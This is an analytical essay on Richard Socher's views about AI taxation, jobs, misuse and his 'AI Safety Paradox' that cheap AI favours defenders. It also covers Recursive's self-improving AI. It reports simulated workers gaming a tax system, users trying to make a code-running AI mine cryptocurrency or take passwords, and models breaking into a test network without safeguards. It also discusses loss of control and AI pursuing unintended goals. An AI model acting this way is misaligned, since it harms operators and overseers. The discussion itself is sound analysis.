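$G$ is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. $a$ is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and $e$ measures how strongly people cut their earnings when they keep a smaller share of them. If society puts no value on extra money for the very rich ($G = 0$), and $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the top rate is 73 per cent.

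The AI planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula. It taxed top earners more heavily and gave larger net subsidies to low earners. The simulated workers also learned to game the tax system, for instance by alternating between high and low incomes to reduce their average rate, but the planner's policy still performed well. When human players replaced the simulated workers, the planner did only about as well as the Saez formula on the same measure. The 16 per cent gain may therefore apply more to simulated workers than to people. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated economy was small and left out human psychology and social relations.

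Socher told Juniper Networks that this work had not yet received wide attention. He recalled it as a project from 2017 and 2018 with "a couple dozen agents", which is more than it had. He said that with the hundreds of millions of dollars that go into language models, researchers could simulate economies much more realistically and find the best taxes and subsidies.

A government could probably use such a model to test a draft tax law against thousands of self-interested programs and find loopholes before accountants exploit them, or to compare several tax schedules under the same assumptions. But computing power cannot determine how much weight to give extra income for the rich.

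The 2020 version also has no employers, no shareholders and no machines that replace workers, so it can't show what happens when income moves from wages to profits. A larger simulation could include them, but its builders would first have to decide how easily AI can substitute for human labour, and if they guessed wrong, its results would be wrong too, even if they were more detailed. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, calls the ease of substitution "the critical variable in AI displacement", and economists disagree about it.

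### Does cheaper AI mean more jobs?

In *Jevons Paradox of Intelligence*, Socher predicts that companies will respond to cheaper language models by automating more processes, and may even spend more in total. The price of using OpenAI's models fell by almost 80 per cent in a year, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He compares this to the Jevons paradox in 19th-century Britain, where steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, but coal consumption rose because cheaper power made engines worth using in many more places.

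That is a prediction about AI use, and the post doesn't mention jobs. A company that automates more processes may well need fewer people.

The extra step comes from Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, the Citadel Securities note quoted in the post that Socher shared on X. Flight argues that if AI lets an engineer do more, engineering work becomes cheaper, and firms that couldn't afford it before will start hiring engineers. This can happen, but it depends on demand. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work on each piece of software and people do the rest, so that each engineer completes five times as much. If wages stay the same, the AI costs nothing and the price of software falls in proportion, then

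$$\frac{\text{jobs after}}{\text{jobs before}} = 5^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, sales grow fivefold and employment doesn't change. At 1.5, the number of jobs more than doubles. At 0.5, it falls by 55 per cent.

Flight assumes that the elasticity of demand is generally above 1. That seems plausible for software, which many small businesses would buy more of if it were cheaper, but less so for tax returns, since most people need only one a year. A Fortune article (2026) makes the same objection and points out that cash machines did not increase bank teller employment in the long run, and that accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew.

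Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a version of Flight's argument. He said that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. According to Fortune (2026), he also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. This speed matters because the argument holds only if people keep their 10 per cent, and AI may learn to do that part too.

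### Software engineers and the missing office jobs

Flight's evidence is job advertisements on the website Indeed. Between May 2025 and April 2026, postings rose 18 per cent each in software engineering and accountancy and 9 per cent each in customer service and banking, while postings overall fell 4 per cent. These four fields are among the most exposed to AI, so the figures are decent evidence that AI was not already eliminating them.

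They are weaker evidence that these occupations are thriving. Flight measures from the point at which software postings began to rise, which makes growth look stronger. If postings had halved before then, for example, an 18 per cent rise would bring them back to only 59 per cent of their old level. An advertisement also doesn't always lead to a hire, and the total doesn't show whether firms want beginners or experienced workers.

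The November 2026 figures on actual employment look worse. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs.

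The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing supports their caution. AI could do little office work unaided in April 2023, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before AI threatened such widespread losses. The size of the gap depends on the starting point. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the chief economist of the same institute, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and got a shortfall of about 3 million.

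Both sets of figures can be right if employers want experienced engineers and have stopped training new ones. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 per cent less. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that computer science graduates were among those facing conditions as bad as in a major recession. So the profession that Socher's post cited as good news is also one of the hardest for young people to enter.

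All this is still far below Socher's forecast. White-collar jobs are a reasonable, if inexact, stand-in for his computer-only jobs, and 64 per cent of the work in them would equal about 20 million jobs. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million, that would be less than a tenth of the 20 million. But his "next few years" aren't over, and firms can automate many tasks before they cut any jobs.

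### How long is the long run?

Socher's main argument for optimism is historical, and over a century or more he is clearly right. He told Thought Economics that nobody wants to go back to working in the fields, as 95 per cent of people did 150 years ago. (That figure is too high for industrializing countries. In the United States it was about half.) Flight adds that American output per person has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 125 years, through electrification, computers and the internet. At that rate, output per person grows about twelvefold over the period.

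Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by almost half while real wages rose by only about an eighth. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period Engels' pause. A weaver who was 20 when the Luddites began breaking machines in 1811 was nearly 50 when it ended. His grandchildren gained from the machines, but the gains came too late to help him much.

Modern workers who lose their jobs to new technology also have lower earnings and less job security for the following decade than people who don't, according to Goldman Sachs research cited in the newsletter of Whiteboard Advisors. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of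 them could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs are poorly paid, and about 85 per cent of the growing ones require a credential.

AI can also hurt workers who keep their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations that use AI heavily with those that don't. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the heavy-use occupations. It was 10.7 per cent lower for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while there was no significant effect for top earners. If this finding holds up, companies are keeping the gains from AI by paying workers less, and the "more equitable access to goods and services" that Socher promised on X would have to come from lower prices.

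### Who pays for the social systems?

Socher didn't say who would pay for his social systems, or whether he meant unemployment insurance, retraining, a basic income or something else. Others have been more specific. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training. The former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded the group, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of the money may come from the companies that sell the automation. Spread over McKinsey's figure of 11 million workers, $500 million is about $45 each.

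Anything much larger would probably need taxes. Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, as Irwin and Brown reported. He prefers this to cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. His plan would be expensive, but it addresses Socher's worry about meaning, because a laid-off bookkeeper who becomes a carer is still supporting a family.

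## 2024 to 2026: misuse by bad actors, and the argument that cheap AI favours defenders

Besides job loss, Socher worries about people using AI to harm others on purpose. In February 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he agreed in part with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who distinguishes between the dangers of intentional misuse, accidental misuse and loss of control, in which AI acts against the wishes of those who run it. Socher called intentional misuse "obviously" real, did not discuss accidental misuse and dismissed loss of control. He expected mostly "people using more and more powerful tools against other people".

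He had seen a minor form of this at You.com. As soon as a company lets its AI run code, he said, some users tell it to mine cryptocurrency on the company's machines and others try to access stored passwords. You.com had to do a lot of security work before it could offer the feature safely.

### Laws against acts and laws against models

In April 2023 Socher explained on Bloomberg's technology programme why he thought it "pointless to try and regulate AI", according to AIX Ventures' *Impossible to Regulate AI, You.com CEO Says*. By February 2024 his position was more moderate. He said that Americans mostly wait until someone is harmed and sues, while Europeans legislate to prevent the harm, as Americans also do with medicines, and he found both legal traditions reasonable. But he criticised the European Union for wanting to restrict models above a certain size.

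Socher did accept laws against particular dangerous acts, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. He said the United States had outlawed this "just a couple of months ago", but he didn't name the rule, and the country had no such national ban. The federal government controlled this research mainly through its grants. It paused some funding in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and then reviewed risky projects one by one. The state of Florida banned the research in 2023.

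The distinction between acts and models is still sensible, since a law against making dangerous viruses applies whatever software the culprit used. But such laws work badly against people who don't fear punishment. Nathan Labenz, the host, pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, and nobody could sue for damages if they succeeded.

Socher also wanted research to stay open, because he thinks openness helps people understand the threats and find defences. He doubted that a freely available protein model would determine whether someone could make a new virus. He argued that few people have a good enough laboratory, and that those who do could already cause harm by older methods. This is a fair point about attackers, but it weakens what he later wrote about defence.

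### The AI Safety Paradox

Security experts have long said that attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to work. Many people therefore expect cheap AI to make matters worse. Socher argues the opposite in a post on his website called "AI Safety Paradox". He uses the term attack vector for one particular way of attacking a system, such as a computer network or a human body. His argument goes like this:

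1. Any system has a large but finite number of attack vectors, $N_d$.
2. Exploiting a vector, or defending against it, costs $c$. Most of this is the cost of intelligence, which is falling.
3. Attackers have a budget $B_a$ and defenders have a budget $B_d$. Both are much larger than $c$.
4. Defenders can use AI to attack their own system, find the vectors and close them. The number they can afford to close is

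$$N = \frac{B_d}{c}$$

5. As $c$ falls, $N$ rises until it reaches $N_d$. By then the defenders have closed every vector, and attackers have nothing left to exploit.

Socher writes that this happens as $c$ approaches zero, but by his formula defenders have already covered everything once $c$ falls to $B_d / N_d$.

Socher thinks defenders usually have more money, because the world spends more on stopping deadly viruses than anyone spends on creating them. He says an attack probably costs less than a defence, but that this stops mattering if both costs approach zero. He also says defenders can predict attacks more easily if attackers have similar AI, for example because it is open source. He thinks the argument that cheap AI favours defenders fails if a system has infinitely many attack vectors, or if attackers cut their costs massively and defenders can't.

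### A worked example

Socher gives no example budgets, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a network has 10,000 attack vectors, its owner has $1,000,000 to spend, and an attacker has $10,000. Both pay $c$ per vector, and the attacker picks vectors at random.

| Cost per vector | Vectors the owner closes | Vectors the attacker tries | Chance that at least one attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
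| $1,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 10 | over 99.9% |
| $200 | 5,000 (50%) | 50 | over 99.9% |
| $110 | 9,090 (91%) | 90 | over 99.9% |
| $101 | 9,900 (99%) | 99 | about 63% |
| $100 | 10,000 (100%) | 100 | 0% |

At $101, each random try has a 99 per cent chance of hitting a closed vector, so the chance that all 99 tries fail is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37 per cent, and the attacker gets in the rest of the time. Cheaper AI helps the owner close more vectors but also buys the attacker more tries, and the two effects nearly cancel out until almost every vector is closed. An owner who has closed 91 per cent of the vectors is hardly safer than one who has closed 10 per cent. The owner gains almost all the protection as the cost drops from $110 to $100.

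Suppose instead that attackers don't choose at random, because both sides use the same AI model and it finds the same weaknesses in the same order, easiest first. At $1,000 per weakness, the attacker finds ten, but the owner, who has a hundred times as much money, has already closed those ten and 990 more. This is probably the best version of Socher's argument, and his remark about open source suggests it. Defenders no longer have to close every weakness, only the ones attackers can find. But they have to search first, and an attacker with an unusual idea or a better model can still get past them.

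By the same logic, giving defenders a new model some months before everyone else would be better than publishing it to attackers and defenders at once. Socher's case for openness is therefore weaker than his argument that cheap AI favours defenders.

### What the formula leaves out

Closing a vector takes more than intelligence, because someone has to install the fix, check that nothing else has broken and perhaps take the system offline. If this work costs $150 per vector in the example, the owner can close at most 6,666 of the 10,000, even if AI finds the weaknesses for free. The attacker doesn't have to install anything, so their costs keep falling as AI gets cheaper. Socher himself names this exception, and it looks like the normal case for many systems.

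It is certainly the normal case in medicine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of the time between. Better AI might shorten the trials, but it can't save much time on a design that took two days. Socher's point about laboratories applies here too. If the laboratory is the bottleneck for someone making a virus, it is also a bottleneck for everyone making vaccines, so $c$ doesn't fall very far when intelligence gets cheaper.

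Some defenders also fail to fix known flaws. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau, through a flaw that had had a fix available for two months. Equifax could easily have afforded to install it. A hospital with old computers and no security staff has a better reason for leaving flaws unfixed, but its patients are still at risk.

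The number of vectors isn't fixed either, because every software update can add new ones. Defenders have to keep searching, and each new weakness stays open until they find it. Two features that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. With 10,000 features there are almost 50 million pairs, and a budget of $1,000,000 covers them all only if each pair costs two cents or less to check. The total is still finite, as Socher assumes, but it can be too large for a defender to check on a limited budget.

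Socher says that millions of viruses are theoretically possible but that only about 40,000 are viable, because of limits on their structure, how they bind to cells and how stable they are. His source is an analysis by a You.com AI agent. In 2025 auditors found many unsupported statements in the reports of You.com's research agent, so this is a weak basis for a claim about biology. It also isn't clear which viruses are being counted as different, and the right number depends on that. The genome of a single flu strain has roughly 13,500 letters, so there are about 40,000 ways to change just one letter. Most of those changes would make no difference to a vaccine, and some would stop the virus from working.

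Even if 40,000 is right, nobody could get that many vaccines separately, because one a day would take about 110 years. Researchers could combine many of them. They could also keep the designs ready until an outbreak, but then manufacturing delays would matter again.

### The supervirus and the super vaccine

Socher gave Thought Economics a more dramatic version of the argument in March 2026. He took a biological attack to be his opponents' best case and tried to imagine the worst possible virus. A virus that killed instantly would not spread, because its victims would die before infecting anyone. So the worst virus would have to infect the whole world unnoticed before it started killing. He considers this close to magic. But if AI made it possible, he said, the people who wanted to prevent it would have far more resources than the few who wanted to do it, and he would "just build a super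 vaccine against all such superviruses".

Socher may well be right that an AI that understood biology well enough to design such a virus could also design the vaccine. But the virus would spread by itself, while the vaccine would need factories, refrigerators, nurses and people willing to take it. The defenders' greater resources would also help only if they started in time, and in this scenario nobody notices the virus until it is too late. Socher would therefore have to persuade governments to vaccinate billions of people before the disease existed.

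His doubts about the scenario itself are a better answer. A virus that stays hidden everywhere for a long time and then kills everyone at once is very far-fetched. A virus that some people notice early would give defenders a chance to use their advantage, though it could still kill a great many people first.

### The evidence from 2026

Cybersecurity now offers some evidence on both sides. The example that best supports Socher is HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Experts had examined the method for two years without finding the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK the day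 after the report, before anyone had put it to use.

This is close to what Socher's post describes, because AI found a weakness for the defenders before criminals could exploit it. It was also an unusually easy case, since no computers depended on HAWK and so none had to be updated. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, so a million dollars would pay for ten like it. Costs will probably have to fall a long way before defenders can afford to cover thousands of vectors at this level of difficulty.

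The cost of at least some attacks is falling quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

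The test supports Socher's assumption that $c$ is falling, but it can't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The network had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. A company could spend the same $168 to test its own network and fix whatever the model found. Whether most companies will do this, and how quickly, matters more than the price.

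The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, seems to count more heavily against Socher's argument about defenders. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. But Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element, that it belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

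If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence of how cheap AI attacks have become. It does more to undermine the idea that a system has a fixed list of weaknesses, because Binance added one when it adopted the tool. A sham job interview is also hard to prevent with a software patch. And the attackers Socher describes are "crazy people" with little money, whereas a government can pay for months of work, and a successful theft pays for many more attempts.

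### Recursive

Socher now runs Recursive, a company that aims to make intelligence much cheaper. It raised $650 million in a round led by the investment firms GV and Greycroft, with money from the chip makers AMD and Nvidia (Chowdhry, 2026, *Recursive*). The company wants AI to run experiments and use the results to "safely improve" itself. Socher told Thought Economics that this would need "much, much less human intervention" than at any other laboratory, and that it might be the last step before superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking.

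The company's co-founder Jeff Clune has written more about the dangers of AI than Socher has. He co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio that urged humanity to prioritize AI safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the dangers for years, but gives three reasons for going ahead. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. He believes someone will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He also thinks self-improvement can make AI safer, because he and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then fix.

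These methods apply Socher's argument in practice, with the AI model itself as the system to defend. Clune promises that Recursive "will prioritize safety and alignment" and do more of this work as its technology becomes more powerful. The promise seems sincere, but it doesn't include a test that a model must pass or a result that would make the company stop.

Critics think the main issue is stopping AI self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was calmer. He said researchers had used AI models to help build the next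 ones for years, and that attempts to have models train better ones had so far brought small improvements and no great creative leaps. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticised Anthropic, which is much larger than Recursive, but Recursive is named after the same goal.

Socher usually replies that such fears make no sense. He told Thought Economics that he saw no reason why more intelligence should bring a wish to kill, and that a superintelligent AI would know it needed people to maintain its servers. You.com's article about the interview, *What Does It Actually Take to Build AI That Works?* (2026), says his opponents contradict themselves by imagining an AI clever enough to destroy humanity but too stupid to see why it shouldn't. This is a decent answer to stories about AI that hates people,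 but it is less convincing against the more common worry that an AI will pursue a goal its makers didn't quite intend. The argument about servers also holds only until machines can maintain them.

In September 2026 You.com promoted Socher's interview with the podcast Latent Space as "Humanity's Last Invention". The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

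In 2024 Socher argued that nobody would pay for AI that sets its own goals. Recursive's investors are funding something a little closer to that than he seems to have expected. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes "open-ended algorithms that drive endless scientific discovery". An AI that chooses its own experiments is still far from one that chooses its own purpose, but Clune himself warns that open-ended algorithms carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise people.

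Self-improving AI could also increase a danger that Socher does take seriously, misuse by bad actors. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies should pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. Socher would presumably reply that defenders will have superintelligence too, since he expects many such systems to keep each other's risks in check.

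That works only if the systems are about equally good. In the Amazon announcement, Socher said that once Recursive's research loops run autonomously, its advantage "will compound". Suppose the cost of intelligence halves every month for the leading company and every four months for everyone else. After a year, the leader's costs have fallen 4,096-fold and everyone else's eightfold, a gap of 512 to 1. If the leader uses this advantage to find and fix weaknesses for everyone, defenders do very well. If someone steals the system, attackers' costs fall far more than defenders', and Socher says his argument breaks down in that case. Clune's pledge covers safety and alignment but doesn't mention protecting the system from theft.
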